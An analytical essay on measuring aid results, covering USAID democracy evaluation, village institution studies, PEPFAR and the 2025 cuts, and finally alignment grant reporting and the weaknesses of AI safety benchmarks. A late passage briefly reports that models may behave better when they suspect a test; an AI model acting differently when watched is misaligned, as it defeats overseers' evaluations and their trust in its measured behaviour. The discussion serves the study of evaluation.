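An official cannot use an average across 165 countries to decide whether to train judges or support local councils. USAID had commissioned a second project under the same research programme to address this problem. It led to the National Academies' 2008 book, *Improving Democracy Assistance*. Mitchell Seligson, who co-wrote the 2007 study, sat on the committee that wrote the book.

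The committee found that USAID had decades of data on outputs, such as the number of judges trained, but very little evidence on whether courts had improved. Democracy work was evidently easy to count, but USAID had counted the wrong things or had not compared the places it helped with places it did not.

The committee proposed a five-year trial of better evaluation methods. USAID would choose three or four common types of project, and two or three beliefs behind its work, such as the idea that services improve when citizens can oversee public spending. It would test these in several countries, with random assignment where possible. Most other projects would need only a baseline, a measure of outcomes and, if possible, a comparison group. A separate fund would pay for the trial, so that country missions did not have to cut programmes. Missions with good records would receive recognition,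 not punishment, for discovering that a project did not work.

One member, Larry Garber, often doubted that such evaluations would be feasible, but the whole committee supported the trial. The committee was also more critical than Natsios of USAID's old evaluation centre. The National Academies wrote that the centre's studies of democracy projects had gathered useful lessons, but that they generally examined how projects had gone rather than formally estimating their impact. The committee added that USAID had spent decades building research partnerships with universities in agriculture and had made no comparable investment when it began working on democracy. This supports Natsios's point that some work lacks good measures because nobody paid for them.

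Researchers have since tested a good deal of governance work. 3ie (2023) found 188 quantitative impact evaluations of programmes carried out in countries while their democracy was declining, but no systematic review of what works under those conditions. DEval's *How to foster and protect democracy abroad*, a German meta-analysis due in 2026, is meant to help answer that question. There are now fewer American programmes to test, because the United States cancelled 97% of its projects in democracy, human rights, governance and peacebuilding in 2025, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades*.

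### Village institutions in Sierra Leone and India

Community-driven development gives villages money to spend on projects they choose, and usually requires them to include people local leaders tend to ignore. Its supporters hope that practice making decisions together will change how villages govern themselves. This hope is close to the Big Push Forward's idea of transformation.

Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011), in *Reshaping Institutions*, tested the idea in Sierra Leone after its civil war. Their study, which Innovations for Poverty Action's *Community Driven Development in Sierra Leone* summarises, covered 2,832 households in 236 villages between 2005 and 2009. Half of the villages, chosen by lottery, each received grants of about $4,700 and months of visits from facilitators who encouraged women and young people to join in.

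People might tell an interviewer that women now had more say just because they knew this was the right answer. So the researchers also gave every village real decisions to make. They let each village choose between two small gifts, gave it vouchers for building materials that it had to supplement with its own money, and gave it a large plastic sheet to use as it liked. Then they recorded who spoke at the meetings, who decided, and what happened to the sheet.

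The programme left villages with better local facilities, such as schools and latrines, but it did not lastingly change how they raised money or made decisions, or how far women took part. The programme's own rules put women on its committees, so a visitor who saw them there could easily have thought it had lastingly increased women's participation.

The researchers could have reached a false conclusion by choosing which results to report. They had more than 300 measures, and at the usual 5% threshold about 15 of every 300 will show a difference by chance. They could have reported that the programme strengthened institutions, because villages more often took minutes at meetings and more women belonged to women's groups, or that it weakened them, because fewer people had voted in the local elections. They avoided this by deciding in advance which measures would test which claim, a safeguard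 that is missing when a donor hears only a programme's best stories.

The same researchers, with Maarten Voors, returned 11 years after the programme began and published *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (2023). The better facilities had lasted, trade had grown, and they now found modest positive effects on institutions. A randomised trial therefore gives some support to Natsios's point about delay. The researchers also asked experts to forecast the results. Policymakers in Sierra Leone were too optimistic and foreign academics too pessimistic, so neither group's forecasts were a good substitute for measuring the effects.

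In India, researchers found larger changes. A 1993 constitutional amendment reserved a third of village council head posts for women, and the reservation rotated among villages in a nearly random order. *Women as Policy Makers* (2004), by Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo, compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan. Councils required to have a woman as head spent more on the things women had asked for, such as drinking water.

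Eyben and Roche had called research on these quotas superficial, and counting wells does reveal little about power. But for *Powerful Women* (2009), Lori Beaman and colleagues played villagers in West Bengal a recorded speech by a council leader, using a man's voice for some and a woman's for others. Men who had never had a woman as council head rated the woman lower, while men who had lived under one did not, although they still said they preferred male leaders. After two terms in which the post of council head was reserved for women, women were more likely to stand for and win council seats open to both sexes.

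This change was highly political, and researchers measured it with recordings and election results. But the quotas came from an Indian law, not an aid project, and they gave women political office. The programme in Sierra Leone gave women a place on a committee that spent a donor's grant, while the chiefs kept their authority. That may be why the results differed, but two studies in such different countries are not enough to be sure.

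### Tracing change that nobody planned

All these researchers chose beforehand what to measure. Political work often succeeds in ways nobody foresaw, so evaluators have developed methods that start from a change and work back to its causes. Natsios's examples show how these methods could be used.

In process tracing, an evaluator lists rival explanations for an event and looks for evidence that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others. Suppose the Asia Foundation believes that its two advisers persuaded the Afghans to add a clause about the courts. An evaluator with no opinion starts at 50%. She then looks for a draft, written the day after the advisers' briefing, in which the clause first appears in their words. She thinks she would find one 60% of the time if the claim were true and 5% of the time if it were false. Finding it raises the probability to

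0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 92%.

If she searches and finds nothing, the probability falls only to about 30%, because drafts get lost. A record that the advisers attended the assembly would hardly change the probability, since they would have attended either way.

Barbara Befani and Gavin Stedman-Bryce explain this use of probabilities in *Process Tracing and Bayesian Updating for Impact Evaluation* (2017) and apply it to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. They argue that it makes evaluators less tempted to notice only favourable evidence. The percentages are still judgements, and a reader who disagrees with them can reach a different answer. The evaluator also would not learn whether the clause helped Afghans.

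Evidence that aid worked sometimes has to stay secret. Green (2014) points out in *Is ‘thinking and working politically’ compatible with results* that many political deals, including most peace agreements, would collapse if the public learned of them too soon. Mary Kaldor, who spoke on the same panel, objected that only openness can keep such work accountable. An agency that brokers deals in private may be unable to publish evidence of its best work, but an agency that has achieved nothing can also claim that its evidence must stay secret.

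Contribution analysis suits programmes whose results have many causes. John Mayne developed it at the office of Canada's auditor general, which Natsios would presumably have counted as part of a counter-bureaucracy. The evaluator writes down how a programme should lead to its result, collects evidence for each step, considers what else could explain the result, and then examines the weakest steps more closely. For the Afghan clinics, she would check whether they had staff and drugs, whether parents brought their children and whether the children got the right treatment. She would also ask how much the end of Taliban rule or better food supplies could have contributed to the result.

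If every step holds, it is reasonable to say that the clinics helped. But the method does not show whether they account for 20 of the 26 percentage points or two, so a donor cannot use it alone to compare the clinics with another use of the money. In *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects* (2019), Giel Ton and colleagues consider how evaluators could combine the method with others that do estimate size.

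Outcome harvesting, which Ricardo Wilson-Grau and others devised, does not use targets. Evaluators record changes in what people and organisations do, ask how the programme contributed to each, and check the answers with people outside it. For de Soto's institute, they might record new property laws and the UN commission on property rights for the poor, then ask the officials involved what had influenced them. This would be more informative than counting the institute's publications. But programme staff usually suggest which changes to record, and they are likely to remember successes better than failures. The method can therefore show that a programme had some successes, but not how often it succeeded.

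Chris Roche, who had helped run the Big Push Forward, appraised methods of this kind with Thomas Aston and others in *Monitoring and Evaluation for Thinking and Working Politically* (2022). They concluded that methods that examine how a cause produces its effect are best for politically informed programmes. They also warned that evaluators have to deal with the power relations inside an evaluation, including whose knowledge is valued.

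Donors were slow to accept such evidence. The Developmental Leadership Program's *Monitoring and Evaluation when Politics Matters* (2012) said they still concentrated on short-term results and overvalued experiments. Two years later, Green reported that Eyben thought little had changed at DFID. He compared agencies that go where the data are to a drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlamp, though he thought people might be getting better at measuring what matters.

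### Hard to measure and worth paying for

Natsios wants to protect work that is hard to measure because he thinks the best work is hard to measure. Even if he is right about the best work, his conclusion does not follow, because other work that is hard to measure may achieve little. Suppose ten of an agency's programmes will transform a country's institutions, and all ten are hard to measure. If another 50 are also hard to measure but achieve little, only one in six of the hard-to-measure programmes is transformational.

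There is some reason to expect many failures in that group. People notice when a vaccination campaign fails because children catch measles, but a failing programme of seminars for officials can continue for years with the officials still attending. USAID's farm advisers in Asia, for instance, kept their jobs until evaluators questioned the farmers.

Natsios's claim that the most transformational programmes are the hardest to measure is also partly true by definition, because his definition of "transformational" excludes programmes that deliver services, however much they change people's lives. Few aid programmes have done more good than the eradication of smallpox, which relied on counting cases.

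A donor can still reasonably take a chance on institutional reform. Suppose a vaccination programme reliably produces benefits worth 100, and a reform programme that costs the same produces 1,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. If the reform has a one in six chance of success, it is worth about 167 on average and is the better choice, but if the chance is one in 20, it is worth only 50 and is the worse one. An official is unlikely to be able to tell which case applies unless someone has checked how many of a few dozen past reform programmes worked, including those that were never publicised.

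## Whether good numbers protect programmes: PEPFAR and the aid cuts of 2025

Agencies often defend results reporting as necessary to keep public support for aid. If they are right, politicians should find it hard to cut a programme with excellent figures. Natsios, however, warned in 2010 that programmes built to produce such figures would collapse when money ran short, because they had no local institutions to sustain them. In 2025 the United States closed USAID and cancelled most of its projects. The cuts also affected the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR), the American HIV programme, which had some of the best figures in foreign aid.

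### Treatment on an assembly line

When President Bush proposed PEPFAR in 2003, he promised that within five years it would prevent seven million infections, treat at least two million people, and care for millions of patients and orphans. Congress then required by law that PEPFAR spend 55% of its budget on treatment, with at least three-quarters of that going to antiretroviral drugs, which suppress HIV but do not cure it. Another 20% had to go to prevention, and at least a third of that to promoting abstinence.

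Randall Tobias, who later brought standard indicators to the rest of US aid, ran PEPFAR from the State Department. USAID and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) managed most of the work abroad. Natsios compares the design to an assembly line, because Washington made the main decisions and the programme looked much the same in every country. USAID's field staff complained to him that they spent virtually all their time on forms and reports.

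PEPFAR counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretrovirals. Natsios objected that many never came back, so the count exaggerated the number on treatment. PEPFAR later dealt with much of this objection by reporting current patients separately from new ones, as well as the number whose blood tests showed that the drugs were working.

They did not address Natsios's main criticism. PEPFAR mostly paid contractors and NGOs, and avoided health ministries, which had little capacity and often could not account for money. In its first five years it spent little on building institutions anywhere except South Africa, whose government would not let it pay for the drugs and told it to concentrate on training. PEPFAR claimed that 32% of its budget went on training. Natsios thought this misleading because the trainees included staff PEPFAR had hired away from local hospitals and clinics, possibly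 weakening them.

He came to see PEPFAR as "a disaster relief program in disguise", and he thought it a great success as disaster relief. But relief work ends when people recover, and people with HIV need the drugs for life.

Natsios had copied the model himself as head of USAID. When Bush announced a $1.2 billion malaria initiative in 2005, Natsios told the White House that if USAID could have it, he would run it exactly as Tobias had designed PEPFAR. He signed a memo setting aside the agency's usual methods, a decision he later described as "capitulating to the counter-bureaucracy". The initiative reduced infections quickly and won support from both parties. He says it wiped out malaria on Zanzibar, but the islands still have cases. He also says it had all of PEPFAR's weaknesses. He chose a design he considered bad for development because he believed it would win political support, and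 for nearly 20 years he seemed to be right about the support.

### What PEPFAR achieved

The usual estimate, repeated in KFF's *The Trump Administration's Foreign Aid Review* (2026), is that PEPFAR has saved 26 million lives. The figure comes from the State Department, which ran the programme, and depends on a model of what would have happened without PEPFAR. Outside research supports the broader claim that the programme saved many lives. Eran Bendavid and colleagues, in *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012), compared the nine African countries they classed as PEPFAR's focus with 18 others. Between 2004 and 2008, an adult's odds of dying were about 16% lower in the focus countries. The study counted deaths from every cause, so it would have captured at least some of the harm if PEPFAR had saved HIV patients by taking nurses away from other patients.

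The effects on other health services were mixed. Karen Grépin found in 2012 that HIV aid in Africa had increased blood testing during pregnancy but reduced some childhood vaccinations. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, cite a more favourable analysis of a longer period, 2010 to 2023, which found that government health spending and the health workforce grew nearly twice as fast in PEPFAR countries as elsewhere. That analysis came from amfAR, an American AIDS charity where most of these researchers work, and PEPFAR did not choose its countries at random. Still, one would expect slower growth in PEPFAR countries if the programme had been weakening national health services.

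### The freeze and the end of USAID

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump paused foreign aid for 90 days so that officials could review it. Four days later a stop-work order halted projects already under way. Theopista Masenge, a paediatrician, was introducing new treatments for children with HIV at a hospital in Mbeya, Tanzania, when someone phoned and told her to stop (Kent 2026, *The Trump administration said it would prioritize ending mother-to-child HIV transmission*).

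In February a waiver let PEPFAR resume testing, treatment, and work to stop mothers from passing HIV to their babies. It excluded male circumcision, which lowers men's risk of infection, and most PrEP, the preventive drugs for people who do not have HIV.

KFF reports that the government cancelled 86% of USAID's awards. Leaked lists suggested that it had ended 71% of the agency's HIV awards, though these made up only about 24% of the money that PEPFAR had planned to spend. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Year Without USAID and What Comes Next* reports that the administration dismissed most of USAID's 5,200 staff and 4,000 contractors and closed its 60 missions. On 1 July 2025 the State Department took over what remained. American funding for health abroad fell by more than $9 billion, or 67%, in a year. Belgium, Germany, France and Britain were cutting aid too.

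PEPFAR kept its name, its drug supplies and most of its patients, and Congress gave it $4.8 billion for the 2026 financial year. But the administration wanted recipient governments to take over. *After US aid upheaval* (Smart, 2026) describes the new arrangement. The United States signs five-year agreements with individual countries, in which the two sides negotiate health targets and the country pays a growing share of the cost. Large international NGOs are no longer the default choice to run the work, and the United States increasingly concentrates on drugs, other supplies and specialist advice.

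By late 2026 the handover was still uncertain. Think Global Health's *Tracking the "America First" Bilateral Health Agreements* found gaps between what countries needed and what the agreements committed them to pay. In July, 120 CDC awards for HIV work were due to expire within about three months, and Kent (2026) reported in *Millions who rely on US-funded HIV/AIDS programs face uncertainty* that nothing concrete was ready to replace them.

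### What the clinics recorded

Honermann and colleagues analysed PEPFAR's records from 31,628 clinics and community sites. The years in the table end in September.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change, all sites | Change, clinics that reported every quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on treatment at year's end | 20.4 million | 20.1 million | −1% | +0.3% |
| People starting treatment | 1.64 million | 1.24 million | −24% | −16% |
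| HIV tests | 83.1 million | 68.4 million | −18% | −6% |
| New diagnoses | 1.65 million | 1.24 million | −25% | −13% |
| Early tests of infants | 660,000 | 530,000 | −20% | −6% |
| Infants starting treatment | 8,308 | 6,857 | −17% | −12% |

The last column matters because PEPFAR's data do not distinguish a clinic that treated nobody from one that sent no report. Between the end of December 2024 and the end of March 2025, the recorded number of people on treatment fell by 3.5 million. At clinics that reported throughout, it fell by about 350,000, or 2%, and had recovered by September. Most of the recorded fall was due to missing reports, but some of it may have been real. Clinics that stopped reporting altogether had been treating 442,000 people, and the records do not show whether those patients found drugs elsewhere.

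A separate study followed nearly 103,000 patients at 189 clinics in Kenya, Uganda and Tanzania. In the first five weeks after the freeze, 59% fewer new patients enrolled than in the same weeks of 2024 (Colliver, 2026, *How U.S. HIV Funding Cuts Quickly Affected Care in East Africa*). The clinics kept treating existing patients, partly because many staff worked without pay.

Patients also had drugs at home. At their last visit before the freeze, half of PEPFAR's patients had received six months' supply and another 36% had received three to five months'. Ministries moved their own staff into HIV work. These supplies, the reassigned staff and the waiver explain why treatment held up better than many models had predicted.

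Prevention fared much worse. The number of people starting PrEP fell by 33%, and spending on condoms and lubricant fell by 93%. PEPFAR also supported 62,541 fewer health workers who worked directly with patients, a fall of 24%. Treatment fell more among children than among adults. PEPFAR treated about 77,000 fewer children in 2025, a drop of 14%, according to GCN's *US HIV funding cuts causing "serious" consequences worldwide, study shows*.

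An official who watched only the total number of people on HIV treatment would see almost no sign of this kind of damage for a year or two. About 400,000 fewer people started treatment in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of a quarter, but that is only 2% of everyone on treatment.

### Deaths, estimated and forecast

The United Nations AIDS programme, UNAIDS, estimates in *Global HIV response falters as reemergence looms* (2026) that 570,000 people died of AIDS-related illness in 2025 and 1.2 million became infected, both the lowest figures in more than 30 years. It also warns that the epidemic could return. The figures are estimated because many of the countries concerned do not register every death, and Frontline AIDS's *UNAIDS report raises urgent questions as global HIV response is hit* advises caution because testing fell so sharply. The lower total does not rule out deaths caused by the cuts,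 since deaths were already falling and might have fallen further without them.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, has said that USAID's closure caused no deaths. The largest forecast is that the American cuts as a whole will cause 14 million deaths by 2030. For HIV alone, *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) cites forecasts of 4.2 to 6.3 million AIDS deaths by 2029 if PEPFAR ended. PEPFAR did not end, so those HIV forecasts are not estimates of the deaths caused by the actual cuts.

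They also cite an estimate that the disruption had already caused more than 120,000 deaths by November 2025. This estimate also came from a model, and it may be too high if the model overstated how many patients lost their drugs. But Rubio's figure of zero deaths is not credible. Even clinics with complete records lost hundreds of thousands of patients for a time, and some of those patients returned late or never. Without treatment, about half of babies born with HIV die before age two. Fewer infants started treatment, which may be partly because fewer were infected, but infant testing also fell, so clinics probably missed some infected infants.

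### Whether the programme collapsed

Natsios wrote that if funding fell, PEPFAR and the malaria initiative "will collapse because they are not sustainable". HIV treatment had not collapsed by September 2025, but his condition was only partly met, because most of the money for treatment kept coming. In Mozambique the United States had been paying about 93% of the cost of HIV services, according to *The impact of the U.S. funding interruption on HIV services* (Moiana Uetela, Tiberi and colleagues, 2025). No ministry could have replaced that money in a few weeks.

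His claim that there was nothing underneath looks wrong, at least by 2025. Ministries reassigned nurses and local staff kept clinics open. The Financial Express reports that HIV funding from donors fell 18% to $7.3 billion, but total resources fell only 6% because some governments spent more. PEPFAR had also changed since its early years. When Congress renewed the programme in 2008, it told PEPFAR to pay more attention to health systems, partly in response to criticism like Natsios's.

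The evidence on prevention gives Natsios's prediction more support. Tests at community sites fell by 42%, and Honermann and colleagues found little sign that other clinics had systematically replaced those that dropped out. Natsios would attribute this to a donor paying for a service that no local institution adopted. But the administration had chosen to stop much of this work, and governments with limited money reasonably put patients who were already ill first.

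South Africa was the one country where PEPFAR concentrated on institutions from the start, but PEPFAR's figures cannot settle whether the country coped better than others, because many of its clinics changed how they reported in 2025. The harder test will come as the new agreements reduce American funding each year. Mike Reid, PEPFAR's chief science officer until April 2026, told Collier that the biggest effects of the cuts were probably still to come.

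### What the numbers could protect

The freeze stopped programmes before anyone had reviewed their results, so good figures could not have helped at first. PEPFAR also had admirers on the right. Project 2025, a conservative plan for Trump's second term, had called it "America's most successful aid program", according to CSIS's *PEPFAR's Golden Era Is Over. It Urgently Needs a Five-Year Transition Plan*.

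PEPFAR's two main agencies offer a better test, because both reported on the same indicators. *Effects of Stop‐Work orders on HIV testing, treatment and programmes* reports that CDC's programmes resumed on 11 February under a court order, while most of USAID's received termination notices. The agencies did not do identical work, but nobody has suggested that better results among CDC's patients explain the difference. The administration wanted to abolish USAID, so a programme's chances of surviving depended heavily on which agency managed it. The malaria initiative, which Natsios had worked to bring into USAID, lost its host agency for the same reason.

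Being easy to count was not enough to protect a programme either. Circumcisions and PrEP prescriptions are easy to count, yet the waiver left them out. The new health strategy does not mention routine childhood vaccination, Natsios's standard example of measurable aid. HIV treatment survived while almost all American democracy projects did not, and the figures may have helped its supporters in Congress. But those supporters could also point to the 20 million people who would become ill if the pills stopped, which was a strong argument even without quarterly reports.

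USAID had tried to protect itself with numbers once before, when Brian Atwood embraced the 1993 performance law to keep the State Department from absorbing the agency. It had indicators and annual reports in place by the 1996 financial year. A 1998 law abolished two other foreign affairs agencies that Senator Helms had wanted to merge into the State Department, but allowed USAID to continue.

USAID's ranking as first of 24 agencies for its performance reports cannot explain why it kept its independence, because researchers only began scoring those reports in 1999, after Congress had made its decision. The system behind the reports may have helped Atwood keep support in the White House, but Natsios credits Hillary Clinton, then First Lady. Meanwhile, the agency lost 30% of its workforce between 1993 and 1996 and closed 26 missions, which left it much less able to use its independence.

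Britain's cuts came more slowly. Aid rose to 0.7% of national income in 2013, while DFID was working to its targets, and the results figures may have made the increase easier to defend. But the government merged DFID into the Foreign Office in 2020 and cut aid to 0.5% the following year, citing the cost of the pandemic. In February 2025 Keir Starmer announced a further cut, to 0.3%, to pay for defence. Ministers were not claiming that aid had failed, so proof that it had paid for more children to be taught or vaccinated would not have answered either argument.

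These three episodes in two countries suggest that good figures help a programme most when politicians are undecided about whether aid works, and much less when a government wants the money for something else or objects to the agency itself. So few cases cannot show how often good figures save a programme, partly because a cut that never happens attracts little attention.

The people who made the cuts can also use figures to defend themselves. According to AVAC (2026), a group that campaigns for HIV prevention, the administration pointed in April 2026 to the stable number of people on treatment as proof that the HIV response was "doing very good". The claim about treatment was roughly true, but the number of people on treatment was the measure least able to show what had gone wrong.

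### Natsios and PEPFAR's architect

Natsios, who describes himself as a conservative Republican, became one of the best-known defenders of the agency he had criticised. Fadel (2025) interviewed him for public radio in *Former USAID head under President George W. Bush discusses the agency's dismantling*. Natsios gave his fullest account in early 2026 at the Council on Foreign Relations, in a debate with Mark Dybul, who had helped to design PEPFAR and later ran it.

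Dybul and Natsios had partly swapped positions. Dybul said that PEPFAR and other donors had burdened countries with parallel systems and taken away their capacity to manage their own health services, which was close to Natsios's complaint in 2010. Natsios now stressed how much USAID had achieved. "We did get very good results, Mark," he said. He doubted that many African governments could take over, and counted 22 failed states on the continent. He had always wanted donors to build institutions before relying on them, which they cannot do by withdrawing suddenly.

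One of the losses Natsios considered most dangerous was a system, begun in 1983, through which USAID and health ministries collected statistics on disease and death. This is consistent with his criticism of "obsessive measurement disorder", a term he coined, because the indicators he disliked were those Washington used to track what its officers had delivered. Ministries can use a national survey to learn how many children are dying and where.

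Dybul thought PEPFAR's data had cost far too much. He said the programme spent nearly $1 billion a year collecting them, about a fifth of what Congress gave it for 2026, and that countries could not see the results. Natsios replied that the data were in the health ministries all along. Dybul gave no source for his figure, which may include the cost of patient records that any clinic would need. But even at half that figure, PEPFAR's reporting would have cost more than many countries' entire health programmes.

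Dybul wanted to keep measuring. He described a grant from the Global Fund, which he had also led, that gave Rwanda half its previous money, set eight indicators and let the country decide how to spend the money. Rwanda exceeded the targets, he said. This resembles Birdsall's proposal to pay for results and leave the method to the recipient. Natsios objected that Rwanda was an efficient dictatorship and a poor guide to the rest of Africa, and that British money paid into the Afghan budget had vanished without trace. Dybul had only 12 to 16 relatively capable countries in mind, so they disagreed more about how to treat the remaining countries than about Rwanda.

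The dispute over whose data these are did not end with USAID. PEPFAR took its public database offline in early 2025, and when the State Department published results in April 2026, it released only the final quarter. *What We Know from the Latest PEPFAR Data* (Kates, Rouw and Nandakumar 2026) found that the department had also stopped reporting on prevention among groups such as gay men, prisoners and displaced people, and that several other indicators had become optional. The recorded number of orphans, vulnerable children and relatives receiving help fell from 6.5 million to 1.7 million, and nobody can tell how much of the fall came from people losing help rather than from gaps in reporting. Eyben's network had argued that funders use results to decide who counts, and a funder can also do this by ceasing to report on a group.

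Under the new agreements, the United States also asks governments for data. In September, Cullinan (2026) reported in *US To Phase Out HIV Support For Namibia After Data-Sharing Impasse* that the United States would stop funding Namibia's HIV programme after 2027 because the two governments could not agree on what information Namibia would share.

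## Papers, benchmarks and headcounts in alignment grant reporting

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Philanthropists and governments fund some of it to make the systems that companies release safer. That result may come years after a grant and depends heavily on what the companies do, so a funder will struggle to trace it to any one project. Papers, benchmark scores and counts of people trained are available much sooner. An alignment funder could plausibly fall into the habits that Natsios and Eyben described in foreign aid. Funders publish their reporting rules, but the effect of those rules on research mostly has to be inferred.

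### What the funders ask for

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants in 2025, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Its grantees normally write no formal reports, according to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*. The staff member who investigated the grant usually phones or sends a form about every six months. When reports are required, it is mostly for legal reasons, as with the short reports on grants to individuals or companies.

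The funder once planned to review every grant in depth and publish the results. Davis (2018), in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins*, explains that the funder dropped this plan because it learned little from tracking single grants closely. It practises "hits-based giving", in which many grants fail and a few successes justify the rest. Staff still record what they learn. A new paper or a filled job counts as an "update", which raises or lowers their expectations of a grant. They reserve the word "impact" for major milestones they are reasonably confident did some good.

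The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asks for much more in its Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for the first round in 2025, told applicants to list their five most relevant past outputs, give a timetable of deliverables and propose research with "clear, tangible outputs". AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the grantee has reported on milestones. Staff check a final report against the agreed outcomes. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that monitoring depends on a grant's size and length but typically includes monthly calls and agreed metrics, some of them non-financial. Deliverables can be papers, code, experiments or prototypes. The scheme began with £15 million, and new partners had raised the total to £27 million by the time AISI published *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

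The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. It sometimes published their outcomes. Its *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* lists one student's outcomes as new publications, favourable press coverage and places on four of the six PhD programmes he had applied to.

Training programmes also publish counts. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with experienced mentors, used such figures to attract applicants in 2026, announcing that it had supported more than 500 researchers, who had co-written over 200 papers with 12,300 citations. This does not show that its funders require such counts. Coefficient Giving has funded MATS, and its *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists more careers devoted to these risks among its aims, but does not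 specify any figures that grantees must report.

These measures belong at different points on the results chain.

| Measure | Level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People trained | Output | Whether they would have entered the field anyway |
| Papers and code | Output | Whether the findings are right and anyone uses them |
| Citations | Early outcome | Whether the research that cites them made anything safer |
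| Alumni working on AI safety | Outcome, for a training programme | What their work achieves |
| Score on a safety benchmark | Indicator of an outcome | Whether the system behaves the same way in use |
| An AI company adopts a method | Outcome | Whether it still works on more capable systems |
| Released systems do less harm | Impact | How much any one grant contributed |

AISI pays for the second row, much as DFID paid its contractors mostly for outputs. Davis's rule that a paper is only an update would have kept Coefficient Giving from the same mistake in its own records. Neither funder's general rules require a benchmark score, although AISI and a grantee could agree to use one as a metric.

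### What a safety benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A score seems closer to the goal than a paper does because it describes how an AI system behaved, but it can rise for reasons unrelated to safety research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined one such reason, that models were becoming more capable in general. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of those scores that varied most across models. This sum captured about 71% of the variation and served as each model's capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by capability agreed with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

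Researchers used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations graded by an AI, to test alignment with human preferences. Its correlation with capability was 79%, while capability tests had an average correlation of 68% with one another, so MT-Bench tracked general ability at least as well as tests designed to measure it. Many other safety benchmarks also correlated closely with capability. A company could therefore train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and advertise this as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing.

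DFID made a similar mistake when it counted pupils who would have been in school without British money. A funder who credits a grant with raising a benchmark score has to ask whether the next model would have scored as high without it. A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still have value, since a more capable model may really make fewer dangerous mistakes. Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

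The models in that study are long out of date, but newer research has found further problems. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model. Some of the disagreement may be legitimate, because "bias" is a broad word and two tests can cover different parts of it. A funder who sees only one score would not know which part it covered.

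*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety tests for agents, which are AI systems that use tools and take actions. Three of the tests had results for the same 18 models, and each model below ranked first on one of the three.

| Model | R-Judge: harmless records correctly cleared | InjecAgent: planted instructions resisted | AgentHarm: harmful work left undone |
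|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |

The tests measure different behaviour, so they need not agree, but anyone who funded or chose a model based on a single "safety score" would pick a different model with each test. Llama-3.1-8B's high score on AgentHarm may partly reflect incompetence, because on this score a model earns credit for any part of a harmful task it fails to complete, whether it refused or was unable to do it.

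Wang and colleagues also found a flaw in R-Judge's headline score. The test shows a model 571 records of what an agent did and asks whether each was unsafe. About 301 of them were. A program that answers "unsafe" every time catches all 301, so its recall is 1, and 52.7% of its accusations are correct, so its precision is 0.527. The headline score, called F1, combines the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ (0.527 + 1) = 0.69

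Five of the 21 models with valid results scored less than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer paid to raise F1 could make a model flag more records of both kinds as unsafe. An easy fix is to average the model's accuracy on safe records with its accuracy on unsafe ones, which gives the useless program 0.5.

Small samples can also mislead. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which suggested a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Few researchers check for such chance results. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed relied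 on single exchanges, although people often use AI systems over many steps.

Better statistics would not help if a model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. Nurses, similarly, may follow a treatment guideline more carefully while an observer is in the clinic, so a good score from such visits is at best an upper limit on how well they usually follow it. Models sometimes write during a task that it may be a test, though this does not prove they would have behaved worse otherwise.

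A funder could still ask researchers to test the same model with and without their new method on several benchmarks, and to report the model's general ability. This would separate the effect of the method from the effect of a bigger model, but it would not solve the problem of models that can recognise when they are being tested.

### Papers and people

A paper is worth counting if it takes work to produce and other researchers have checked it. AI is greatly reducing the work of producing papers, but not always the work of checking them. A computer can check a mathematical proof if somebody writes it in the right form, but a person usually has to judge whether an alignment experiment was a fair test and whether its conclusion follows. As papers become easier to produce, the number of papers will be a worse measure of how much useful research a grant paid for, and reviewers will have less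 time for each one.

Citations are harder to produce on demand, but they arrive late and keep accumulating. When it advertised its summer 2026 programme, MATS reported more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. It later reported 200 papers and 12,300 citations, a rise of about a third in papers and two-thirds in citations. Much of the rise in citations may come from old papers that no one has done any more work on.

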